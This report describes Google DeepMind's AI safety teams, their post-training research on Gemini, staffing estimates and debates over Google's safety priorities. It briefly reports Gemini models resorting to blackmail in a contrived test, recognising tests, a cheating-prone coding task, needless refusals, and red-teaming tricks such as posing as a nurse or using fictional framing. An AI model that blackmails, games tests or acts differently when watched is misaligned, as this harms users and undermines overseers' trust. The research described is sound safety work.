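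- changing the data a model first learns from, for instance by adding artificial examples or giving some material more weight;
- post-training the main text model and adapting it to uses such as Search;
- using Google's most capable models to find weaknesses in its AI products, and making those products harder to attack;
- testing image and video models, and adding separate classifiers to catch harmful output.

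To see how this works, suppose someone asks Gemini how much paracetamol an adult can safely take in a day. The question is ordinary, but a person planning an overdose might ask it too. The team could work on the model's answer in several steps:

1. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to imitate good answers. A good answer here would give the usual limit, warn that many cold remedies also contain paracetamol, and tell anyone who has taken too much to get urgent help.
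2. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers and training rewards the better ones. Developers would give a low score to a wrong dose, but also to a needless refusal.
3. In automated red teaming, another AI model tries to provoke a dangerous answer. It might claim to be a nurse, or ask how a character in a novel could poison herself.
4. Developers use the successful attacks to improve the training data or the filters around the model.
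5. Testers measure how often the new version gives harmful answers and how often it refuses harmless requests.

The last step needs two measures. The unsafe response rate is the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless but dangerous-looking requests that the model refuses. If a model gives 20 unsafe answers to 1,000 harmful requests and refuses 150 of 1,000 harmless ones, the rates are 2% and 15%. A model that refused everything would have an unsafe response rate of 0% but an over-refusal rate of 100%.

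Google's *Safety tuning*, a guide for developers who use its open Gemma models, warns that too much safety tuning can also make a model lose other important capabilities. The guide adds that safe behaviour depends on the application. Hospital staff, for example, may need details about overdoses that a children's homework app should leave out.

Gemini has to serve many such applications. Shah told Wiblin in December 2025 that a single set of model weights had to satisfy perhaps 100 requirements, such as following instructions, speaking many languages and running fast. A change that improved safety could unexpectedly make the model worse at another requirement. Google could update filters outside the model more easily, but Shah said they could not solve every problem. For example, a filter could block a newly discovered trick for getting overdose instructions, but it could not teach the model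 to explain a safe dose clearly.

Google also tests for present-day harms before every launch, including whether a model will help write suicide notes or incite violence. Shah said the company would not launch a model if the results were bad enough, though he gave no numerical threshold.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training often changes mainly the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of a model's answer. A model that refuses reliably in tests may therefore have learned little more than to begin with a refusal, and an attacker who gets it past that opening may still obtain the harmful answer. Ordinary further training can also undo the protection. Qi was an intern on Gemini Safety in August 2024, but his listed affiliation was Princeton University, so the paper is not necessarily the team's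 work.

Gemini Safety's results are harder to find. Shah said in 2024 that Google DeepMind usually did not publish its practical safety work, because most of the effort went into making existing techniques work in products. That is reasonable, but it means job advertisements are some of the best descriptions outsiders have of what the team does.

### Voices of All in Alignment

Reviewers would mostly agree on what makes a good answer about paracetamol, but they might disagree about whether a family should tell a dying grandmother her diagnosis. Some would put her right to know first, while others would want the family to protect her from distress.

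Standard post-training handles this badly. Suppose 60% of reviewers prefer answer A, which urges the family to tell her, and 40% prefer answer B, which supports keeping the diagnosis from her. The "noisily rational" model of human choice from Dragan's field would estimate the difference in value as:

R(A) − R(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

The estimate is the same whether every reviewer is slightly unsure or two groups firmly disagree. If developers train the model hard to maximize reward, it will give answer A almost every time, even though two in five reviewers preferred B.

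DeepMind researchers had raised this problem soon after ChatGPT's release, in work on a language model that looked for compromises. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's new language model makes compromises*, they criticized the usual methods for treating people's preferences as uniform and unchanging. They thought this assumption made sense for tasks such as summarizing a text, where reviewers can use fairly objective criteria.

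Voices of All in Alignment, or VOICES, worked on the same general problem. Verena Rieser, a specialist in conversational systems, founded the team within Google DeepMind's GenAI unit, according to an undated Deep Learning Indaba profile, *Research Scientist at Google DeepMind*. The team had joined Dragan's organization by August 2024. The profile describes it as an interdisciplinary team that aimed to make frontier models safer and more usable for diverse communities.

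Google DeepMind advertised for a VOICES research engineer to build "fair, democratic, & inclusive algorithms", help collect data from people, and study risks that arise from how people interact with AI. The engineer would work with Scalable Alignment and the product teams for Gemini and Bard. Google renamed its Bard chatbot Gemini in February 2024, so the advertisement probably dates from around the time of Dragan's announcement or earlier.

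Little else about the team is public. The profile and the advertisement describe the team's aims, not its results, and the compromise-seeking model is not evidence of what VOICES achieved. It is unclear how the team divided its work with Gemini Safety, whose 2026 advertisement also included fairness and making models "work for everyone".

### The 2024 exchange about practical work

In August 2024, a reader of the AGI Safety and Alignment Team's research review asked why the team's "bread and butter" was not practical safety, meaning methods that developers could use immediately and keep improving as attackers found new weaknesses.

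The reader thought a company like DeepMind was much better placed to do this than a university. Its researchers could examine the systems around a chatbot as well as the model, and they had enough computing power to test methods at full scale. A weakness in one of the few models most people used would also affect many users.

Shah did not dispute these advantages, but replied that other teams, including Gemini Safety, were already using them. He thought most practical work had little bearing on misalignment. He guessed that doing only practical work would slow AGI safety research about tenfold, but he was not estimating how much safer it would make Google's products.

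He still wanted ASAT to do some practical work, partly because it would eventually have to put its own research into practice and needed the experience. But he said practical work should not be the team's main activity "while models are still not that capable". A shift toward practical work as models became more capable would therefore be consistent with his 2024 view.

Shah said there was no sharp line between Gemini Safety and ASAT, and that several ASAT projects and most Gemini Safety projects aimed at methods the teams could test immediately. Alex Turner, an ASAT researcher, was working on activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activations as it runs.

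ASAT moved further towards practical work in 2025. Google DeepMind's *The GDM AGI Safety & Alignment Team Is Hiring for Applied Interpretability* announced a new group that would use models' internal workings to make products safer. By December, Shah thought the main difficulty was getting changes into Gemini without breaking something else, rather than deciding what changes to make. He told Wiblin that his team increasingly needed people who would "do the obvious thing and land it" rather than look for the ideal solution and write a paper about it.

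### Why ASAT turned to current Gemini models

In July 2026 Shah and Farquhar described Deep Alignment, a relatively new area of ASAT's work. Its researchers look for methods that can align current Gemini models and are likely to work on future systems too, then work with the Gemini teams to put them into production. Shah and Farquhar gave three reasons why ASAT no longer avoided such work.

Methods that align today's models may carry over to the similar systems that will later speed up AI research. This assumes that developers will keep building and training models in broadly similar ways, and that more capable models will not fail in completely new ways. If a future model reasoned in a form that nobody could read, for instance, experience with today's models might be less useful.

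In the December 2025 interview, Shah told 80,000 Hours that success in aligning current systems "isn't really that much evidence" about the problems that worried him most. Those problems arise when AI makes arguments people can't follow or thinks in ways they can't understand, which current models don't yet do.

The two positions are compatible if the first systems to transform AI research are not far beyond human ability. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) wrote that ASAT typically had in mind AI with roughly human "raw intelligence" that dramatically speeds up progress through other advantages, such as working faster. Methods tested on Gemini might work on such a system without working on a superintelligent one. Even so, they expected much of the work on current AI not to carry over to systems that pose significant risks, so Deep Alignment depends on choosing projects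 that will.

ASAT's next reason is that choices made now may shape later models. Shah and Farquhar give the example of readable reasoning, which developers could lose by training models in ways that make it harder to understand. The argument assumes that a model's good or bad habits persist from one generation to the next and would be hard to change later, but not that current and future models are alike in every respect.

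They also wanted to prepare for the possibility that dangerous systems arrive very soon. If a Gemini model released in the near future did the research that produced its successors, Google would need to have aligned that particular model. Researchers can prepare for this without thinking it is the most likely outcome, but they have to assume that they can get useful improvements into Gemini in time. Shah's account of how hard it is to change the model makes that uncertain.

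While ASAT spent a growing share of its effort putting research into practice, Farquhar and Shah planned to continue its longer-term research on methods for very powerful systems, including amplified oversight. They admitted that their focus on future systems had probably made them late to some useful work on present ones.

### How post-training shapes Gemini

Shah and Farquhar cite three write-ups as examples of Deep Alignment's research. The interpretability team published all three as informal updates on how Gemini acquires its behaviour during training.

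The first, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, examined which stage of training determined how safe the models were. The researchers applied only supervised fine-tuning, with Google's usual data, to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had not yet been through post-training. They compared these models with the released versions, which had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

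They compared the models on several kinds of test:

- unsafe answers and needless refusals;
- ethical dilemmas, including whether the model realized it was being tested;
- a programming task in which the model could cheat instead of making its code faster;
- 50,000 anonymized prompts from people who used Google's AI Studio for free.

The two versions' behaviour was "remarkably similar" across the tests. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the later stages to matter more. They concluded that SFT was a promising place to improve Gemini's safety. In the paracetamol example, the answers Gemini learned to imitate might therefore matter more than the later rewards.

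The experiment shows the combined effect of SFT and the initial training, so it can't establish how much SFT contributed by itself. AI models did much of the scoring, and the researchers thought many of the problems flagged in the AI Studio prompts were probably false alarms. They also warned that the result might not hold for other companies' models or later versions of Gemini. One reader of Google DeepMind's post offered another explanation that the comparison can't rule out, which is that the company's reinforcement learning for safety might be poor.

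### Why deleting bad examples did not work

If Gemini learns a bad habit from SFT, the obvious solution is to delete the examples that show it. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, published in June 2026, investigated why this often works badly. The researchers studied three habits:

- expressing distress when a user repeatedly says that an answer is wrong;
- doubting that the year is really 2026, which they tested with 800 requests to summarize recent documents;
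- resorting to blackmail in a highly contrived test.

They took 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model that did not show these habits. For each prompt, they had Olmo's original training answer, which came from other companies' models, and a new answer from Gemini 3.1 Pro. They then trained an early version of Gemini 3 Flash on the same prompts with different sets of answers.

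When trained on Gemini's answers, the model still doubted the date and resorted to blackmail. Both habits largely disappeared when it was trained on the original Olmo answers, and answers from two other models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, gave results similar to Olmo's. The habits therefore seemed to come largely from the "teacher", the model that wrote the training answers. Distress, however, decreased when the researchers switched to Olmo's prompts, and the choice of teacher had little effect on it.

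The researchers then looked for the answers responsible. They found 734 prompts for which Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date, and 540 for which one of the answers involved role-play. The first group turned out to control date confusion, and the second controlled blackmail:

| Answers for the relevant group | Answers for all other prompts | Did the habit appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Yes |
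| Olmo's | Gemini's | No |
| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini's | Yes |

Replacing the answers removed the habit, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The researchers suspected that related behaviour elsewhere in Gemini's answers sustained the habit. They thought Gemini blackmailed because it tended to role-play, so any training that taught it to role-play could bring the blackmail back. In one test, using Gemini's answers for 89 of the 10,000 prompts increased blackmail.

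Olmo probably avoided blackmail because it was not capable enough to spot the opportunity, so that result needs some caution. Date confusion is a better example, though less alarming. Together, the two examples suggest that someone who finds bad medical advice in Gemini's training data should replace it with good advice, not just remove it.

The experiment also gives some support to ASAT's argument that present choices can affect later models. If Google uses one Gemini model to write training answers for another, the new model may pick up the old one's habits. The researchers noted that this could also be useful, because developers could pass on good behaviour once they had a teacher model that showed it.

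### Teaching Gemini good principles

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits* describes an attempt to instill good traits in Gemini, beyond correcting individual faults. The researchers listed a few such traits and used AI to generate training material from the list. They trained versions of Gemini 3 Flash on documents about a Gemini with these traits, on conversations in which it showed them, or on both.

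The conversations worked well even in situations very different from the training examples, such as long exchanges with a user who had increasingly severe delusions and tasks in which an AI agent was under pressure to act unethically. The documents were less reliable. Early versions of the model could describe the traits in them but did not consistently show those traits in conversation.

Training also had side effects. The researchers wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, but it began to do so all the time, even when someone asked "What is 1+1?" Each example was reasonable on its own, but together they made the model ask too often. The generated conversations also included no use of tools such as a search engine, which sometimes made the model worse at using them. Mixing in ordinary training data helped.

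To catch such problems before training, the researchers built a system that searched for overused patterns. It found that many answers opened by validating the user's feelings, which the researchers suspected might encourage delusions. Removing those examples reduced the pattern in the model's answers from 26% to 20%, but the model did no better on the test of resisting delusions. All the versions trained on the new conversations still did much better on that test than the original model.

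A reader objected that a model might learn to talk about its good character while behaving badly. The researchers' tests of AI agents partly address this objection because they covered the model's actions as well as its writing. But a model that recognized a test, as Argon sometimes did, could still pass it.

### How the teams were supposed to work together

Google's plans for Gemini Safety were also changing. Google DeepMind's *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026), a job advertisement from June, said that filters and refusal training were "not enough" for AI agents that carry out long tasks. Developers had designed these methods for single exchanges. For example, an agent that manages someone's prescriptions could place several orders that each look harmless but together supply enough medicine for an overdose.

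The new scientist would belong to Gemini Safety and work closely with both the AGI Safety team and the larger Gemini post-training group. The job was to turn alignment research into training methods, apply them to Gemini, and find out whether they made the model safer in use as well as on tests. Deep Alignment was trying to do much the same from the AGI research side.

In the advertisement, Google asked for someone who could "influence stakeholders" and "resolve incentives", which suggests that the scientist would have to persuade Gemini's other developers to accept a safety change rather than order it. The advertisement doesn't show how well the teams cooperated.

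## How much the AGI safety team grew

In August 2024, ASAT's researchers wrote that their team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. They gave no headcount, but when a reader asked for one, Shah replied that any number between 30 and 50 was defensible, depending on where one drew the team's boundaries.

Shah's range covers AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety, the two halves of ASAT. It excludes people who worked on present-day safety or on adversarial robustness (making models harder to trick). This leaves out most or all of Gemini Safety's staff, so neither the range nor the growth rates measure Dragan's whole organization.

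### From percentages to people

The two growth rates compound:

1.39 × 1.37 ≈ 1.90

The team therefore nearly doubled between the end of 2022 and August 2024. Dividing Shah's range by each rate in turn gives its approximate size at earlier dates:

| Date | If the team had 30 people in August 2024 | If it had 50 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 16 | 26 |
| End of 2023 | 22 | 36 |
| August 2024 | 30 | 50 |

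On these figures, the team gained 6 to 10 people in 2023 and 8 to 14 in the first part of 2024. At the 2024 rate, it would have grown by about 60% in a year, though hiring is rarely steady.

Each column has to use one definition of the team, because comparing the narrow count for 2022 with the broad count for 2024 would make it look as if the team had tripled, from 16 people to 50. Shah calculated the growth rates with a single boundary, which he called "specific but arbitrary". He expected other boundaries to give similar results, but they might not. For instance, if Frontier Safety grew much faster than AGI Alignment, a definition that included more of the people who test models would show faster growth.

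The rates also describe net growth. A team of 22 reaches 30 whether it recruits eight people and loses nobody or recruits ten and loses two. ASAT's researchers did not publish the number of departures.

### What the reorganization can explain

The 39% growth in 2023 came before Google announced Dragan's organization in February 2024. Dragan had agreed to take the job by early December 2023, so she could have influenced that year's hiring only at the end, if at all. Shah wrote in a February 2025 Google DeepMind job advertisement that the company had continually supported the AGI safety team's growth since 2016, and the 2023 growth fits that history. The merger with Google Brain may also have brought in some researchers, but there is no public record of how many.

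The 37% is harder to attribute. Some of these people joined after the announcement, but Farquhar and Shah told applicants in July 2026 that hiring usually took at least a couple of months, even though they were trying to shorten the process. If hiring was no faster in 2024, many of the people who started that spring had applied before Google announced the organization. The reorganization is a more plausible cause of growth that summer, when Dragan had been in charge for several months and was building up a group in the San Francisco Bay Area.

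A larger team does not necessarily mean that more people at Google were working on safety. If a team hires eight people from outside the company, Google has eight more safety researchers. If five of the eight instead transfer from Dafoe's governance group, where they were already testing models for dangerous capabilities, Google has only three more. A transfer from a team that makes Gemini more capable would add a safety researcher without adding an employee.

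This matters for ASAT because it grew out of two older teams, Alignment and Scalable Alignment, and took in work that had overlapped with other groups. Some of the growth would just be the merger if Shah's starting figure counted only his own team, but not if it counted both. He did not say which he counted, or how many of the newcomers were already at Google. The team did recruit from outside, but the 37% can't be divided into hires and transfers.

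### Why staff mattered more than computing power

Shah wrote in early 2025 that people were "by far" the team's biggest resource bottleneck. He thought more computing power would help a little, but did not expect a shortage to hold up the team's projects in the foreseeable future.

Shah estimated that extra staff would have about ten times the impact of the same percentage of extra computing power. For example, if adding four people to a team of 40, a 10% increase, raised the team's impact by 5%, then by his estimate 10% more computing power would raise it by about 0.5%.

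Shah compared percentages, not costs, so the comparison does not show that money spent on staff does ten times as much good as money spent on computing power. Shah also did not say how much computing power the team used, so outsiders can't tell whether 10% more of it would cost more or less than four salaries.

Shah limited the estimate to 25% because he thought that if a team grew by more than that quickly enough, one more person could make it less effective. He did not explain why, but new researchers need supervision, which takes up their colleagues' time. His estimate therefore can't be used to argue for doubling the team very quickly. ASAT had grown by more than 25% in the first part of 2024, but Shah gave no exact time limit, so this doesn't prove that it grew too fast.

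Shah did not say whether the team was short of staff because Google funded too few positions, because too few applicants were good enough, or because the team held back to avoid growing too quickly. He expected the jobs to be competitive and thought the team would probably not hold another public hiring round in 2025, which suggests that suitable applicants outnumbered the positions. But ASAT was also selective. By 2026 it was looking for people who already believed that AGI might come soon and could threaten humanity, and only a very small number of applicants reached the final interviews.

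Staff also spent some of their time coping with Google's computing tools. Shah thought these were very good for large experiments, but he had been able to run small ones faster as a doctoral student. He expected any company that spends heavily on computing to make some choices that use its chips more efficiently but take more of researchers' time. Such choices suited ASAT poorly because it was short of researchers, not chips. The team used outside tools for small experiments where it could, and it was recruiting engineers to improve Google's own.

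Shah told Wiblin that by December 2025 the team's need for software engineers had grown relative to its need for machine learning researchers, because the main difficulty was now getting changes into Gemini. A few engineers who could get an existing method into Gemini might therefore have helped more than ten more researchers with ideas for new ones.

Shah's tenfold estimate may also be out of date. In July 2026 ASAT let applicants use AI coding agents in all its engineering interviews, and expected most who didn't to fail. Coding agents use computing power to do work that engineers would otherwise do. As they improve, additional computing power can replace some additional staff, which would make the difference between the two smaller than it was in early 2025.

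### Comparison with Anthropic and OpenAI

In the same 2025 advertisement, Shah responded to the complaint that Google's bureaucracy stifled research by comparing his team with its counterparts at Anthropic and OpenAI. He estimated that Google DeepMind and Anthropic had produced similar numbers of AGI safety papers in 2023 and 2024, and that OpenAI had produced fewer. He thought Anthropic probably had a substantially larger safety team. OpenAI's team had changed drastically in size, but he thought it had probably been about as large as Google DeepMind's before people began to leave. He concluded that Google DeepMind's researchers had been more productive per person overall.

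Shah called this a "very dumb baseline approach" and pointed out two weaknesses. Counting papers ignores their quality, although he didn't think quality would change the result much. It also ignores unpublished work, which may be much of what a company's safety team does. For example, a method that stops Gemini from helping someone build a weapon might never appear in a paper.

The number of papers per person also depends heavily on which month's team size one uses, because ASAT nearly doubled in size during the period. Its members had also supervised roughly 50 outside researchers in the past year, as many people as ASAT had on the highest estimate. If Shah counted their papers, he was dividing the work of a much larger group by the number of ASAT's employees. He made the comparison while trying to recruit people to the team, and gave neither the number of papers nor the team sizes he had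 assumed.

His remark about OpenAI has some outside support. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported a former researcher's claim that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left. Her article appeared in August 2024, the same month ASAT announced its 37% growth. The two teams may have been similar in size at the start of the year, but ASAT was growing while OpenAI's team was shrinking.

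Outside estimates of team sizes vary widely. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that Google DeepMind had 30 technical safety staff, Anthropic 40 and OpenAI 15, and separately listed another 10 people in governance at DeepMind. The staff counts are in full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one. They are intuitive guesses based on team web pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research.

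The survey's figure of 30 people in 2025 is probably too low, since it would mean that ASAT had stopped growing or even shrunk since August 2024. One reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, and the author agreed that the counts for fast-growing companies might be too low. Another reader suspected that the whole survey was missing a third to a half of the people in the field. If that were true of Google DeepMind, its real number would be 45 to 60.

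The survey also estimated that technical safety staff across all organizations had grown by about 21% a year. ASAT grew faster than that in both 2023 and 2024, but the comparison is weak because the survey assumed that every organization had always been its present size. This gives DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. The assumption overstates the field's early numbers and understates its growth.

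A later count used a much broader definition. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, argued that AI companies invest very little in safety staff compared with what they spend making their models more powerful. The companies had refused to give her numbers, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to the Mint version of her column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* That was at most about 3.4% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees.

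Anthropic had 119 of the 373, which leaves 254 across the other three companies. Olson did not give a separate number for Google DeepMind.

| Estimate | People counted | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah, August 2024 | AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety | 30–50 | Not covered | Not covered |
| *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | Technical safety staff (full-time equivalents) | 30 | 40 | 15 |
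| Glass.ai, March 2026 | Anyone found to work on safety, including temporary fellows | Not given separately | 119 | Not given separately |

The two counts for Anthropic differ by a factor of three. Anthropic may have hired a lot of safety staff between the counts, but differing definitions probably explain much of the gap. Glass.ai included people who worked on security or on protecting users' mental health, and even participants in bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still said Glass.ai's estimates were too low, but would not provide better ones. A Google DeepMind spokeswoman told Olson only that the company had "an extensive team" contributing to safety.

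### The team's size in 2026

There is no public headcount for Dragan's whole organization, and Google has published none for ASAT since August 2024. Google DeepMind as a whole had about 4,000 employees, according to Mint. Shah's range would be about 0.75% to 1.25% of that number, but it is older and covers only ASAT. King's Responsibility team had about 90 people, but they can't be used to estimate the size of Dragan's organization because they were never reported as part of it.

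The team has probably grown since 2024, but recruitment gives only a rough idea of how much. In 2025 Google DeepMind advertised for researchers and engineers to form the new applied interpretability group. At the end of that year it was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI, according to Wiblin's summary of his interview with Shah. In July 2026 ASAT was recruiting in every area of its work, including two relatively new ones, Deep Alignment and stress testing. Some of the new staff will have replaced people who left, as Engels and Chughtai did that summer.

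A new headcount would also be hard to compare with the old one, because by July 2026 Frontier Safety's work had spread from ASAT to what Shah and Farquhar called "a huge number of teams across Google". Google's security teams, for example, helped ASAT build systems to monitor AI agents inside the company. An engineer who maintains those systems does work that ASAT considers important for AGI safety, but would not be counted as a member of ASAT. Including such people would raise the total even if ASAT had hired no one.

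## What the reorganization showed about Google's priorities

Google's critics and its own researchers disagreed about why the company supported AI safety. In February 2024, TechCrunch suspected that Google wanted to look responsible after Gemini embarrassed it. A year later, Shah argued that Google had long taken AGI safety seriously and funded it.

### The suspicion that Google wanted to look responsible

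TechCrunch began its report on the new organization with Gemini's mistakes. The chatbot would describe a Super Bowl that had not happened yet, invent convincing citations about the loss of the Titan submersible and, with the right prompt, write deceptive material about the coming US presidential election. Policymakers were unhappy that people could produce disinformation so easily. Google had recently cut thousands of jobs, and it would not say how many people the organization would hire. A new safety unit could have been a low-cost way to answer the criticism.

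The dates only partly fit this explanation. Dragan had agreed to take the job by early December 2023, within days of Gemini's launch, so Google did not create the post because of what Gemini did in early 2024. It may still have timed the announcement with the bad press in mind. Google also already had reason to worry about its image, because its earlier chatbot, Bard, had got a fact wrong in its first advertisement.

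Dragan told TechCrunch that DeepMind would "soon" commit to a framework for assessing the risks of its models, the one promise she made there that outsiders could check. Google published the Frontier Safety Framework less than three months later. That is some evidence that Google wanted more than good publicity, but OpenAI and Anthropic already had such policies, so Google had other reasons to publish one.

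Safety work done to protect Google's image can still be useful, since users are safer if a chatbot stops inventing doses of medicine. Concern about image explains Google's support for Gemini Safety better than its support for ASAT, because few customers would notice progress on debate or interpretability.

### Shah's defence of Google

Some people in the AI safety field accuse AI companies of "safety washing", which means funding safety research to discourage regulation or attract talent and money. In ASAT's February 2025 job advertisement, Shah replied that this does not fit DeepMind's history, because when its founders started the company in 2010, only two small organizations were doing much work on AGI safety and there was little to gain from joining them.

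The founders' early interest in safety is good evidence about them but weaker evidence about Google, which bought DeepMind four years later. By August 2026 Suleyman had left and Hassabis no longer managed the laboratory. Their early interest also can't show what Google would do if safety conflicted with an important product or contract.

Shah next pointed out that Google had funded an AGI safety team since 2016, and that researchers and computing power are expensive. He was unsure whether Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, had spent more on technical AGI safety than Google had on this one team. He had only skimmed a list of the funder's grants and gave no figure for Google. If the comparison is roughly right, Google was one of the field's largest funders, though the sum was small for a company of its size.

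He also cited the Frontier Safety Framework, which people across Google had to approve. He thought they would have ignored his team if DeepMind did not take AGI safety seriously. However, the first version contained no commitments, so they gave up little by approving it.

Shah conceded that not everyone whose support the team needed took AGI safety seriously, and that more urgent work could push it aside. He thought what mattered was how much harm this did. He was recruiting for his team, which gave him a reason to present Google favourably, but he could describe its internal workings in a way TechCrunch could not.

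### Cheap and costly signs

A company's actions reveal its priorities only if a company with different priorities would be less likely to take them. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(action if the company cares) / P(action if it does not)

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a company cares about safety. If 90% of companies that care would create a safety organization, and 75% of those that do not would too, the announcement raises the observer's estimate to only about 55%. If instead the company delays an important product, and 30% of companies that care would do that compared with 5% of those that do not, the estimate rises to about 86%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why outsiders usually learn more from expensive actions.

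| Action | Cost to Google | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New name and organization chart | Very low | Announced in February 2024 |
| Published safety policy | Low, unless it restricts Google | The Frontier Safety Framework, which leaves Google much discretion |
| More staff | Moderate | ASAT nearly doubled between the end of 2022 and August 2024; no headcount for the whole organization |
| Computing power | Potentially high | Enough for ASAT's projects in early 2025; amount not published |
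| Delaying or restricting a product | High | Staged release of Gemini 4 Argon in 2026 |
| Giving safety staff power to stop a release | High | None for ASAT, whose role is advisory |

Google spent money to expand ASAT, but much of that growth came before the reorganization. The evidence on computing power is harder to judge, because a small team can have all the computing power it needs without using much.

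Google's handling of Argon is the strongest evidence that it prioritized safety. Google kept the model from most customers while it strengthened the safeguards, which probably cost it some revenue. But an attack that used Argon could have damaged Google too, and it is unclear how much Dragan's organization influenced the decision.

Shah rejects part of this way of judging companies. In his interview with Wiblin, recorded on 4 December 2025, he said people should judge Google by work that makes AI safer. He said he would refuse requests that only required Google to make a sacrifice to show its allegiance to the AI safety community. For example, a company could boast that its staff spent 1,000 hours examining a model even if they ignored the results.

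Wiblin objected that outsiders can predict a company's future behaviour only from its present behaviour. Shah agreed, but wanted them to look at useful work, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, reports to governments and research on future risks. Shah's objection is weak against the costly actions in the table, because staff, computing power and the ability to delay a model all help with safety directly.

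The argument is stronger against written commitments. Shah recalled that a few years earlier, many people wanted to add alignment research to models' training data so that AI could help with the research. Opinion later shifted towards removing it, partly because a model might learn from it how to evade its developers' safeguards. A company that had promised to include it would have had to either follow a bad policy or break its promise.

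Shah also doubted that companies keep such promises. Anthropic had used the word "commit" in the first version of its safety policy and later weakened the wording. He trusted Google's statements more because the company was "very paranoid" about saying anything it might not do. This is a fair defence of cautious language, but when a company promises little, it is also hard to show that it has broken a promise.

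He favoured giving outside auditors enough access to check a company's work in detail, rather than relying on its commitments. Hassabis later proposed a similar idea, a US standards body to evaluate the most advanced models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, welcomed the proposal but thought it was far from enough to address the dangers Hassabis described. Companies would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, so Google gave up little by supporting it.

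### Advice without a veto

Listeners' most common question for Shah was whether his team could veto the training or release of a future AGI. In *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, the interview transcript, he answers that the team's role is "advisory". If Pichai disagrees with its recommendation, his decision stands.

Shah described what happens when he thinks something is wrong:

1. He takes the problem to Dragan, his manager.
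2. If she agrees, she takes it to the next level of management and recommends against launching the model.
3. More senior executives decide what to do.

Shah said that Dragan had begun as head of safety but by then jointly led Gemini's post-training. He did not say whether she still ran the whole AI Safety and Alignment organization, but she remained his manager.

Her new position gave her considerable influence over how Google trained Gemini, so safety concerns could reach someone able to change the model. It also gave her a conflict like Kavukcuoglu's, because she was now partly responsible for delivering the model that Shah's team might want to delay.

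Shah disliked the question about a veto because it assumed that safety researchers and the company were adversaries. He saw his job as giving executives the information they needed to decide well. That works as long as executives and researchers want roughly the same things. A veto would matter if their goals differed. There is no public example of Shah's team recommending against a launch, so outsiders can't tell how executives would respond.

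Shah did describe a milder conflict over how much time to allow for testing. Google tries to release a model soon after it is ready, and the safety team can ask for more time to test it, "but it's not an infinite amount". Shah therefore preferred not to tie tests of dangerous capabilities to a launch date. Researchers could test an earlier model, set the warning threshold well below the dangerous level, and assume that the next model would not be far more capable. He made an exception for tests of a model's tendency to misbehave, which small changes in post-training could greatly affect.

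If AI progress is as smooth as Shah expects, this gives testers more time without making Google less safe. It also means a well-run safety team might rarely delay a product, so the lack of known delays is only weak evidence that Google ignores its researchers.

### Carrying out safety work

Shah told Wiblin that his team found it easier to decide what to do than to get it into Gemini. He had raised part of this problem before the reorganization, in 80,000 Hours' 2023 interview *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*. He argued there that knowing how to align AI would not be enough, because managers would also have to choose the right methods and know how to apply them.

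By the end of 2025 he could describe the practical obstacles in more detail. A monitor that checks a model's answers and alerts a team is fairly easy to add. A method that reads the model's internal activations and changes the software around the model is much harder, because several teams have to work on it. Extra checks can also make Gemini slower or more expensive to run.

Shah thought AI companies did care about safety, but he suggested that outside researchers treat them as apathetic. A company could make only a few safety improvements at a time, so researchers needed to explain exactly what it should do and why this would not harm the rest of the product.

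These difficulties are partly technical, but they also depend on Google's priorities. Suppose a new set of training examples makes Gemini less likely to deceive users but slightly worse at mathematics. Google can accept the loss, have engineers look for a better version, or leave the examples out. How Google usually decides such cases would be better evidence of its priorities than an organization chart, but Shah did not describe it.

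The reorganization could help by bringing safety researchers closer to the people who train Gemini, and Dragan's move to post-training fits that purpose. It is less likely to have changed many minds about AI risk. DeepMind used to survey its researchers on the subject, and Shah recalled that, with perhaps one exception, those who had changed their views said it was because they had seen AI become more capable, for example when OpenAI released GPT-4.

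### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI made a much more specific promise when it announced its Superalignment team in July 2023. It said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people, and it aimed to solve the main technical challenges within four years. Google did not promise Dragan's organization a specific share of its computing power or set a deadline.

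The OpenAI team also had a very senior leader. Ilya Sutskever ran it with Jan Leike, who had been in DeepMind's safety group in 2016. Sutskever was a co-founder of OpenAI, its chief scientist and a member of its board when the team began. Dragan's organization had no leader of that rank, though Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, sponsored ASAT.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it, despite the promise and Sutskever's rank. It moved the team's remaining work into other research groups. Sutskever had lost his board seat after joining the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. He and Leike both resigned the same month the team was disbanded. Leike wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it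 never received the promised 20% of computing power.

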